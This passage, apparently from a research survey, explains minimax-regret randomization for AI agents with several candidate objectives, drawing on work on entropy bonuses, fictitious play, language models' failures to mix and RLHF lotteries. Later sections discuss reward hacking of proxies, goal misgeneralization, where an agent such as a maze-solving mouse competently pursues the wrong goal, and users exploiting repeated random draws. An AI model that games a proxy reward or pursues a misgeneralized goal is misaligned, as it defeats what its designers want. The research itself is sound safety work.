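Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found more signs that people accept a lottery run by someone else but do not make their own. More than 400 people chose between betting on the color of a chip from a bag with one red and one blue chip, to win €10, and betting on a chip from a bag of unknown composition, to win €10.20. Among those who made only one choice, about 50% gave up the extra 20 cents to avoid the unknown bag. Other groups made one choice for red and another for blue, sometimes among further choices, and a die decided which one counted. Betting on the unknown bag both times then works like Raiffa's coin,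 and only 25% to 29% of people in these groups consistently avoided that bag. It made little difference whether the die was rolled first, with the result in a sealed envelope, or after the chips were drawn.

In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after people had made their single choice. In some theories this removes the benefit of a mental coin toss, so people who had been hedging that way should have avoided the bag more often. Baillon and colleagues found no sign that they did.

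The closest evidence on whether people keep to their plans comes from *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, by Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues. Participants chose bets on an urn with balls of three colours, both before and after a signal. Most of the ambiguity-averse participants satisfied consequentialism, meaning they judged their bets by what was still possible. People who think that way are likely to reconsider after a draw too, although a coin toss, unlike a signal about a ball, gives them no reason to.

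## Working out a mixed policy for an agent with several candidate objectives

An automated agent can stick to the result of a lottery more easily than a person can, because a program can act on a random draw without reconsidering it. But its designers may have written several reward functions, which are rules for scoring the agent's behaviour, without knowing which is right or how probable each one is. They can apply minimax regret by treating these candidate objectives as the states and the agent's *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation, as the options.

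A policy's payoff under an objective is the average total reward it would earn if that objective were the right one. If the rows of the A/B table are policies and its columns are objectives, the best mix still gives B a weight of 0.375. This problem is harder than the earlier one, though, because the agent may have an enormous number of policies, and A's payoff of 10 under objective 1 and B's payoff of 6 under objective 2 may be on unrelated scales.

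### Replacing policies with occupancy frequencies

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent takes an action, and its current situation and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next situation. Computer scientists call the situations "states", but the agent can see which one it is in, so they are not states in the sense used for regret. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

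Regan and Boutilier avoid listing policies by describing each one through its *occupancy frequencies*. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent is in situation s and takes action a, with each later step discounted by another factor of γ. If r(s, a) is the reward for that action, the policy's value is

the sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all situations and actions.

For the frequencies to be consistent, the discounted number of visits to each situation must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all situations. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy this condition are the frequencies of some policy, which takes action a in situation s with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f over all actions in s.

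For a short list of objectives, the designers first find V*(i), the highest value any policy achieves under objective i. They then solve this linear program:

minimize z

subject to V*(i) − (value of f under objective i) ≤ z for every objective i,

with f consistent and non-negative. If there is one situation and one step, this is the same program as for a regret table. Regan and Boutilier's example of allocating computing resources to two servers has 90 situations and 10 actions. It has 10 to the power 90 deterministic policies, but the program needs only 900 frequencies and z.

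Often the designers know only a range for each reward, which gives infinitely many possible objectives. Regan and Boutilier start with a few of them, solve the program, find the objective under which the solution has the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. Finding that objective is the slow part. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the problem is NP-hard when rewards are given as ranges. Planning one step at a time, as programmers do for ordinary Markov decision processes, would overstate the regret because it would let the opponent switch objectives at every step.

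The calculation also shows which rewards are worth asking about. Regan and Boutilier simulated a user who answers questions about whether a reward exceeds a given number. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, choosing questions by their likely effect on regret brought maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point the agent no longer needs to hedge, even though many of the rewards are still uncertain.

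### Drawing once per episode or at every step

The consistency conditions are linear, so a weighted average of two policies' occupancy frequencies also satisfies them and is therefore the occupancy frequencies of some policy. This policy usually randomizes in situations where the two original policies act differently. The probability it gives each action depends on both the weights and how often each original policy reaches the situation.

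Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies. Under policy A, it walks into the ward and leaves the supplies on a shelf. Under policy B, it calls first, enters only if someone answers, which happens a quarter of the time, and hands the supplies to a nurse. If the robot tosses a coin to choose a policy before each of 1,000 deliveries, it enters the ward about 500 times under A and 125 times under B, so it uses the shelf on about 500 of its 625 visits, or 80%. If it instead randomizes at every step, it must choose the shelf with probability 0.8 once inside, not 0.5, to get the same result.

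| Method | Supplies left on shelf | Supplies handed to nurse | Deliveries that combine parts of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss per delivery | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Even chances at every step | 31.25% | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Chances from the averaged frequencies | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |

The first and third methods have the same expected reward under any objective that attaches rewards to situations and actions, but they produce different behaviour. In a tenth of deliveries under the third method, the robot walks in without calling ahead and then interrupts a nurse, which neither policy would do. If that matters, the designers should include whether the robot called ahead in the description of its situation. Under the averaged frequencies, the robot then uses the shelf after walking in unannounced and finds a nurse after calling ahead, so it no longer mixes the two policies within a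 delivery.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends switching policies only between episodes, because switching during an episode is likely to make behaviour erratic and suboptimal. The warning about suboptimal behaviour fits the second row of the table better than the third. But if the agent faces the same choice many times in an episode, making one draw per episode carries the same all-or-nothing risk as a health service making one shared draw for all its patients.

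*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example of the same trade-off. Randomly choosing one of two policies at the start of each episode, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, does better on average than a particular deterministic policy on both of the agent's objectives. But the results vary so much between episodes that some users may prefer the deterministic policy.

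An agent may not need to randomize often. With two objectives, the best mix needs at most two deterministic policies, by the same argument as for two states. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes mixes of two policies that differ in just one situation, so the agent randomizes only in that situation.

### When a compromise makes randomizing unnecessary

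An agent can sometimes average actions directly. If it must stop at a point on a line and doesn't know whether its target is at 0 or 20, it can stop at 10. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, use a problem like this in which the loss is the squared distance to the target. Stopping at 10 gives a loss of 100 wherever the target is. Choosing 0 or 20 with equal probability gives a loss of 0 or 400, for an expected loss of 200. These losses are also regrets, because an agent that knew the target could reach it with no loss.

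No lottery can do better than 100. The expected squared distance from a target equals the squared distance between that target and the lottery's average position, plus the lottery's variance. The average position is at least 10 away from one of the targets, and variance only adds to the loss. With other loss functions, a lottery can do better than the best fixed position.

| Loss | Worst loss at position 10 | Worst expected loss of an even lottery over 0 and 20 |
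|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 100 | 200 |
| Distance | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of distance | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| 1 for any miss | 1 | 0.5 |

The compromise wins when each extra unit of distance costs more than the last, and the lottery wins when being slightly wrong is almost as bad as being completely wrong. (A compromise that is one of many policies has to pass the test given earlier for tables with more than two options.)

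Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A machine part has an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 minus the squared difference between c and the slip. Setting c to 1/2 gives a maximum regret of 1/4, whereas choosing between 0 and 1 by coin toss gives 1/2.

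### Training against the worst objective

Agents usually learn by trial and error, not by solving a linear program. Eysenbach and colleagues show that an obvious way to train a cautious agent, which is to repeatedly train it on the objective where it currently does worst, fails on the target problem. An agent at 0 does worst if the target is at 20, so it learns to go to 20. It then does worst if the target is at 0, so it goes back, and it keeps cycling forever without trying 10.

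The solution is fictitious play, in which each side replies to the average of the other's past choices. The agent starts at 0 and the opponent picks 20, so the agent moves to 20. The opponent then picks 0. The record now has one target at each end, so the agent's best reply under squared distance is their average, 10. If the opponent next picks 20, the average rises only to 13.3, and each new target moves it less as the record grows. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated point that had to cross a plane with nine zones of unknown value. Fictitious play found a policy with a good worst case, while training on the current worst objective kept cycling. Neither method worked with a simulated car, which is harder to steer.

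Their algorithm ends by training a policy that does best against the averaged opponent. This works for the target problem because 10 is the only best reply. In the A/B table, A and B are equally good replies to the least favourable prior, so the final policy could be A alone, with a maximum regret of 6. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a maximin example of the same failure. One action earns 3 per step on the first objective and nothing on the second, and another does the reverse. Either action is a best reply to the worst-case weights but earns nothing on one objective, whereas an even mix earns 1.5 on both. The agent therefore also has to average its own past policies, for instance by storing them and drawing one per episode.

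Averaging can also be slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so that halving the error takes at most about four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game with ten actions per player, in which halving the error takes about eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed games in which the error shrinks as slowly as one likes. With 116 actions per player, halving it can take about 1,000 times as many rounds. These games are contrived, but they give a reason to check the bounds on regret instead of assuming that a long run has converged.

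### The units of each objective

In a choice between medical treatments, one scale measures health in every state. Candidate objectives may have no common scale. Multiplying a reward function by 5 does not change which policy is best for it, so a designer could write objective 2 either way. But the change raises B's payoff under objective 2 from 6 to 30, and with it the regret of A. The weight on B goes from 6/16, or 0.375, to 30/40, or 0.75. (Adding a constant makes no difference, as with the windfall in the first example.)

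One remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Both gaps are then 1, and the weight on B is 0.5. This assumes that complete failure on one objective is exactly as bad as complete failure on the other. It also makes the weights depend on policies that nobody would use. Suppose the agent could also follow a disastrous policy that scores −90 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2. The range of objective 1 grows from 10 to 100, so A's advantage over B shrinks to a tenth of the range. The weight on B rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

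*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) discusses a method for agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right. The method divides each theory's scores by a measure of their spread, so that every theory has the same variance across the available choices. In the A/B table this also gives 0.5. Extreme policies also affect the variance, and the paper shows a case where the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret violates that axiom too, so an agent that used both could be sensitive to the set of available choices in two separate ways.

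A third approach is to ask people. Regan and Boutilier point out that a question about the size of a reward can be posed as a *standard gamble*, in which a person compares an outcome with a lottery over two others. If someone is indifferent between a result and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, that result is worth 0.6 on a scale from worst to best. This puts the candidate objectives on a common scale if they all have the same best and worst outcomes and the same difference in value between them. That assumption may be reasonable when the uncertainty is about one customer's tastes, but rival ethical theories are unlikely to have even the same best and worst outcomes.

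| Scale | Gap under objective 1 | Gap under objective 2 | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Objective 2 multiplied by 5 | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Each range set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each range set to 1, disastrous policy available | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

If all the objectives share a unit, such as money or hours of delay, the designers should keep it. Otherwise they need to judge how large a shortfall under one objective would be as serious as a given shortfall under another. No formula can make this judgement, and rescaling every objective to the same range only hides the fact that it has been made. The designers can, however, recompute the mix for a few defensible exchange rates between the objectives. If the weight on B ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across those rates, the figure of 0.375 is much less precise than it looks, because it depends on the choice of units.

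### Allowing only deterministic policies

An agent with one known objective always has an optimal deterministic policy, but with several candidate objectives, forbidding randomization can greatly increase its worst-case regret, as in the A/B table. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows that randomized policies that depend only on the current state can achieve every efficient trade-off between objectives, while deterministic ones may miss some. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can count steps instead of randomizing. It could pick B on three of every eight steps, for an average regret close to 3.75 if discounting is slight. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses such time-varying policies as a substitute for random ones.

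Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, say that an agent generally has to randomize to hedge, but that a deterministic policy is enough if the uncertainties about different actions are independent. Their argument uses an opponent who sees each action before choosing its consequences, like the thief who watches the guard arrive. If the opponent has to move first, independence doesn't remove the need to randomize. Suppose A yields 0 or 10 and B yields 0 or 6, in any combination. A still has a maximum regret of 6, while the lottery that picks B with probability 0.375 still has 3.75.

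Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, provide some evidence on how much restricting agents to deterministic policies increases regret in practice. They study agents that prepare a few deterministic policies in advance and pick one after learning which environment they are in. On every benchmark, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy. They describe the restriction as apparently mild because these small sets often have little or no regret, but that judgement is about agents that learn their environment before they act.

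In one benchmark from Lutz and colleagues, an agent crosses a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes in one of seven possible layouts, and reaching the goal is worth 1. The best single deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 1.00, so in at least one layout it forgoes essentially the whole reward. If the agent can choose between two policies after learning the layout, the maximum regret is zero. An agent that never learns the layout could choose between those two policies with a coin toss. In every layout it would have an even chance of using the right one, and the other could lose at most 1, so its expected regret would be at most 0.5. Lutz and colleagues did not compute the best randomized policy, which might do better.

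In this grid, the environment varies but the objective doesn't. The maintenance benchmark is closer to having several objectives, because its 18 versions differ only in the costs of repairing and replacing a machine. The best deterministic policy for the smallest machine has a maximum regret of 555, or roughly 0.56 per step. Solving the linear program for occupancy frequencies would show how much randomizing could reduce that regret.

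Allowing randomness can also make the calculation easier. For a finite list of objectives in a known environment, the linear program finds the best randomized policy quickly. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even one best deterministic policy is NP-hard, and their program proved its answer optimal within five minutes in nine of 13 single-policy problems. Mastin and colleagues found the same contrast for routes and similar problems. The advantage depends on knowing the environment's dynamics. Engelen and colleagues prove that when these are uncertain, finding the best randomized policy is also NP-hard.

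Designers may still want deterministic policies, for example because a regulator has to approve each one. If they will learn the right objective before the agent starts work, preparing several policies is better than mixing them. In the example of the slipping machine part, choosing among calibrations of 0, 1/2 and 1 after learning the slip cuts maximum regret from 1/4 to 1/16.

### Policies trained with an entropy bonus

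Many learning programs already produce randomized policies, but for a different reason. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus, on top of its reward, for acting unpredictably. The bonus is a coefficient α times the *entropy* of the action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. When the agent makes a single choice, the best policy under this rule picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/α).

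Researchers often say such policies are robust to mistakes in the reward function. To relate this to minimax regret, suppose the designers train on the average of the two objectives in the A/B table, which gives A a reward of 5 and B a reward of 3.

| α | Weight on B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 5.28 |
| 3.9 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.50 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 5 |

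A little randomness can improve the policy, but too much makes it worse. At one value of α the policy matches the minimax-regret mix, but the designers would have to solve the regret problem first to find that value. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a simulated running robot trained on an altered reward. Adding some entropy improved the robot's performance on the true reward, but adding more made it worse.

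Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, state exactly what such training guarantees. They measure randomness as closeness to a reference policy, which here chooses all actions equally often. They prove that, for a certain set of changed rewards, the policy's expected reward is at least its original expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference. For a single choice, the set contains every change for which

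the average over actions of exp(reduction in reward/α) is at most 1.

The condition is strict because it allows one action's reward to fall only if another's rises. With two actions, neither reward can fall by more than 0.69α. If the designers train on objective 1 and the right one is objective 2, A's reward falls by 10 and B's rises by only 6. The average reward falls, so no value of α brings objective 2 into the set. A larger α widens the set but lowers the guaranteed reward. Because the guarantee is about reward rather than regret, it resembles maximin more than minimax regret.

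Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, concluded that maximum-entropy policies are not robust to changes in the reward they were trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy. In both papers, the opponent's options depend on the agent's policy rather than coming from a fixed list of candidate objectives. The kind of randomness also matters. According to *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), random actions protect mainly against changes in particular situations, while spreading visits across many situations protects better against widespread changes.

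*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) makes a more direct link to regret. It considers an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds at an unknown task. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and the agent forgets each attempt. If it always looks left, it may search forever. It minimizes the expected number of attempts by choosing each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here, it would look left two thirds of the time and need 1.8 attempts on average. An entropy bonus can produce this policy with a suitable reward. But this kind of regret counts failed attempts and averages them over known probabilities, so it is not maximum regret. An agent with a memory would try the left jar first and then the right, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average.

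Companies that train language models on human judgements use a related penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses separate coefficients for this penalty and for a second adjustment, which marks down answers whose reward is uncertain. With the second coefficient set to 1, an answer equally likely to deserve 0 or 2 counts as 0.57 instead of its average of 1. The two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, so making the model more random may not by itself protect against a wrong objective.

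## Judging whether an AI agent should randomize over objectives

The linear program returns a mix for any list of candidate objectives, whether or not a lottery suits the agent's task. Designers can rule out many unsuitable lotteries by looking at how they will use the agent. Checking whether the list includes the right objective is the hardest part.

### Many similar decisions or a single irreversible one

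If a delivery robot's objectives have the payoffs in the A/B table and it draws a policy before each of 1,000 deliveries, its average regret will be close to 3.75. An agent that decides once where to build a dam can't average out a bad draw, so its designers should use a lottery only if they can accept the largest possible regret.

Whether the agent can undo its choice also matters. If it can, the designers may learn from complaints about the robot's first deliveries that one objective is wrong, and then drop it. After an irreversible decision this evidence comes too late, so postponing the decision is often better than randomizing.

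### Whether copies of the agent draw separately

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent. If it draws one objective at random and installs it in every copy, or gives every copy the same random seed, all the copies make the same mistake.

Copies of a language model may all make the same choice even when each is told to randomize. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability. When the probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found much the same with six newer models and nine target probabilities between 1% and 99%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the action with the higher target probability in every reply unless the target was 50%. If a fleet of such agents were told to follow B with probability 0.375, they would all follow A, and the maximum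 regret would be 6.

The problem is easy to fix with an external source of random numbers. When Foster let the models request random numbers, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, which is about what chance alone would produce. But in a game where the models had to work out that they should randomize, some ignored the generator. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions when one prize was large. It is safer to have ordinary software make a separate draw for each copy of the model and carry out the result, so that the model cannot skip or repeat the draw.

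### Whether anyone can exploit the draw

A user who sees what an agent did and asks again can exploit randomization, like the thief who watches the guard arrive. Suppose a user benefits from policy B, and each request triggers a fresh draw that selects B with probability 0.375. The user then has about a 90% chance of getting B within five attempts. Designers can prevent this by fixing the draw for each case, so that repeated requests give the same result.

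Another weakness is that a model's draws can follow a pattern. When Foster showed the models their own earlier choices, some models filled quotas instead of drawing independently. Asked to choose an action with probability one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 runs. Independent draws would give that count in about 12. Quotas are ideal for splitting a population, but anyone who has seen the first nine choices can usually predict the tenth.

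Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain in the game by studying half of a model's choices and then playing against the other half. Even with the random number generator available, the gain was between 4% and 14% for four of the six models. Copies of a model tend to follow the same patterns, so an opponent who has studied one copy may be able to exploit the rest.

### Whether one policy can serve several objectives

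A compromise can make the lottery unnecessary. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) starts with a case where no compromise is possible. A robot gets a reward of 1 for each turn it spends on the left square under one objective, or on the right square under another. It assigns the left objective a probability of 50.1% and cannot learn more. It maximizes expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

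Armstrong argues that an agent should pursue the likelier objective when no action serves both, even though this looks reckless. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would agree to this policy before knowing which objective would turn out likelier. Going back and forth would waste turns on the square in between. That person would find it equally acceptable for the agent to pursue an objective chosen at random.

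Minimax regret ignores the probabilities and selects an even lottery, which cuts maximum expected regret from 1 to 0.5 per turn. When the left objective has a probability of 50.1%, the lottery lowers expected reward by only 0.001 per turn. If the probability were 90%, the loss would be 0.4 per turn, and designers who trusted that probability would have little reason to randomize.

Armstrong then adds two squares. One pays 0.7 under the left objective and 0.5 under the right, and the other does the reverse. The robot that maximizes expected reward now moves to the first new square, which raises its expected reward from 0.501 to about 0.6. Either new square alone has a maximum regret of 0.5, the same as the lottery over left and right, but without the risk of earning nothing. An even mix of the new squares lowers the maximum regret to 0.4.

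A similar case comes up in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski. An agent thinks it equally likely that its goal is to make paperclips or to make staples, and it could also make an object that serves as both. If the combined object needs less than twice the material, making only combined objects is best under both expected value and minimax regret. If it needs more, an agent that maximizes expected value may as well use all the material for paperclips. A minimax-regret agent can divide the material equally between paperclips and staples, which guarantees half of the best result.

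Asking someone which objective is right is often the best compromise. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that the robot's policy makes sense only because the robot can't find out. If asking settles the matter but lowers the payoff by c, its regret is c under every objective. With the payoffs in the A/B table, the agent should ask whenever c is below 3.75.

### Whether the right objective is on the list

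Minimax regret limits the shortfall only under the objectives that the designers have listed. If they list objectives 1 and 2, but the right one is a third that nobody thought of, the rule puts no limit on the shortfall.

| Expected payoff | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Missing objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −40 |
| Modest policy | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lottery with 0.375 on B | 6.25 | 2.25 | −46.25 |

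The modest policy gets no weight because its expected payoff under the least favourable prior is 3.375, compared with 3.75 for both A and B. The lottery has an expected regret of 51.25 under the missing objective, although the designers calculated 3.75. If they had listed all three objectives, the best mix would have been about 90% the modest policy and 10% A, with a maximum expected regret of 5.4.

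Under any objective, listed or not, a lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of its policies' payoffs. Randomizing therefore protects an objective missing from the list only if at least one of those policies happens to serve it.

There is a general reason to fear that none will. Designers usually write down *proxies*, simple stand-ins for what they want, and *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by dividing a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Strong optimization favors outputs with a high total reward, including those where only the spurious part is high. In one of the paper's examples, training on a reward that seemed to predict people's approval lowered the share of outputs they approved of.

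Each policy in a minimax-regret lottery may be optimal for its own proxy, and so may have pushed that proxy to the point where it no longer tracks what the designers want. A hospital robot tuned for speed and one tuned for saving energy might both ignore patients in the corridor, in which case choosing between them at random doesn't help the patients.

Demski raises a similar objection to agents that put probabilities on several objectives and maximize the weighted average. If each objective is not quite right, the average is another objective that is not quite right. The incentive to hedge is also weak. Without further assumptions, an objective needs more than half the weight to guarantee that the agent takes it into account at all. Suppose ten objectives are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted 10%. A policy that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth averages 0.9, while a policy that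 scores 0 on those nine and 1 on the tenth averages 0.1. An agent choosing between these policies sacrifices the tenth objective completely.

An agent that uses minimax regret hedges more strongly. With only those two policies available, it chooses each with probability one half, so every listed objective has an expected score of 0.5. This protects an objective that the designers wrongly thought unlikely, which matters because, as Armstrong notes, learning methods that favour simple objectives tend to give the right one a low probability. But it gives the same protection to any absurd objective on the list.

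Neither method helps with an objective that is missing from the list of candidates. Demski calls the assumption that one of the candidates is correct *realizability*, and doubts that people have an exact utility function that could be on the list. Armstrong is more optimistic about this approach, but thinks that getting the ideal objective onto the list with enough probability is probably the most important problem in the area.

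Demski is more hopeful about a different use of randomness called *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a trusted policy might take. No action is then more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great, even if no listed objective measures that harm. If the trusted policy causes an accident with a harm of 1,000 once in 10,000 actions, its expected harm is 0.1 per action, and the quantilizer's is at most 1. A full optimizer might cause the accident every time. A lottery over two extreme policies lacks this protection because it does not stay close to ordinary behaviour.

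### Replacing the list with a wider set

Designers can also replace the short list with a large set of possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy in the situations a reference policy encounters. They train the agent to do well under the worst function in this set. If the right reward is in the set, the agent's improvement over the reference policy is at least

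r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(d − g²),

where g is the agent's average proxy reward and d measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. Rewards are in standard deviations, and the reference policy's average proxy reward is zero.

With r = 0.6 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 if d is 1, the smallest value possible, but −0.2 if d is 2. A high proxy score therefore does not guarantee an improvement if the agent had to behave very unusually to get it. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that relied on a single proxy. The guarantee does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation does not limit how bad they could be. It also applies to reward rather than regret, so it is closer to maximin than to minimax regret.

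In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) get candidate objectives by training many neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience, each with a different random start. Their predictions are mostly similar in familiar situations and differ more in new ones. The algorithm repeatedly samples N of the networks and improves the policy against the average of the k lowest rewards. If k equals N, this is ordinary averaging, and if k is 1 and N is large, it is close to maximin. The "regret" in the algorithm's name refers to a way of comparing actions during learning, not to the minimax-regret rule. For language models, the adjustment for uncertain rewards in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* covers the same range, from the average to the worst case.

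In one experiment, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an agent to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed it pictures of clothing, without rewards. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. When the algorithm worked out a policy for each picture separately, using the worst of 20 networks, the agent asked 89% of the time. With letters it asked 68% of the time, and it guessed mainly when a letter looked like a digit. When the algorithm used a single policy for all the clothing pictures, the agent asked at most 29% of the time.

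Asking for help is a compromise option, so this caution does not depend on randomizing. If any of the ten labels could be right, guessing at random has a maximum expected regret of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for asking. If only two labels are plausible, a coin toss between them has a maximum expected regret of 0.5, which is better than asking. Random guessing and asking tie when four labels are plausible.

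A second experiment shows how an agent can recover the missing objective. A simulated car had encountered obstacles only beside the road, and then encountered some on it. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the ordinary policies drove at nearly full speed. The method worked because some of the networks had inferred that hitting an obstacle on the road would also be bad. If none had, the worst case would have given no reason for caution. More data can help. With only 1% of the digit images and slightly noisy rewards, the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably earned a reward, and the caution disappeared.

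### Minimax regret over environments

The experiments most directly about minimax regret and wrong goals involve a different kind of uncertainty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

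Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of reward. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training finds a policy within ε of the best average. If the share of distinguishing mazes is no more than ε, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard. For example, if 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it may lose nearly all its reward later if most mazes are distinguishing.

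The second theorem shows that if a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the mazes. An opponent who looks for high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Maximin training can fail here because its opponent may prefer mazes where even the best policy earns little. Regret is low in these mazes, and the mouse may learn nothing from them.

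Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. In the second, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and in the third it collected keys to open chests. They compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Both methods store mazes with high regret and replay them, and one, called ACCEL, also edits them to create similar mazes.

| World | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
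|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

In the first world, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. ACCEL did well in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided it could calculate the best possible reward in each maze exactly. When it had to estimate this from the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that maze, it did worse than ordinary training in the third world. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so ACCEL underestimated the agent's regret there.

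The uncertainty in these experiments is over environments, and the designers have a reliable reward for the true goal in every maze. They need to know that goal, though not which wrong goal the agent might learn. A list of candidate objectives may not include the true goal.

The agents also don't need to randomize as a hedge. Each one sees the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze and reduce maximum regret to zero. If the agent could not see which environment it was in, some regret might be unavoidable and the guarantee would be weaker. For example, if the states in the A/B table were two environments that looked identical, an agent using the minimax-regret mix would earn 6.25 if it only ever met state 1, where it could have earned 10. An unknown objective is like a hidden environment in this respect, so the experiments lend little support to randomizing over objectives.

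### Language models trained on conflicting preferences

Designers can list the objectives more completely when those objectives belong to people they can ask. Companies usually train language models by fitting a single reward to people's comparisons between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to randomize where people's preferences conflict.

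A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to answers so that no other answer or lottery beats it by majority vote on average. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. Under RLHF, a model would probably settle on one colour because of random variation in training.

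*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a maximal lottery is a maximin mixed strategy in a zero-sum game whose payoffs are majority margins. Nash learning trains a model towards this lottery by having the model compete against earlier versions of itself. The worst case in this game is a rival answer that would win more votes, not a person whom the chosen answer serves badly, so the result can differ sharply from that of minimax regret.

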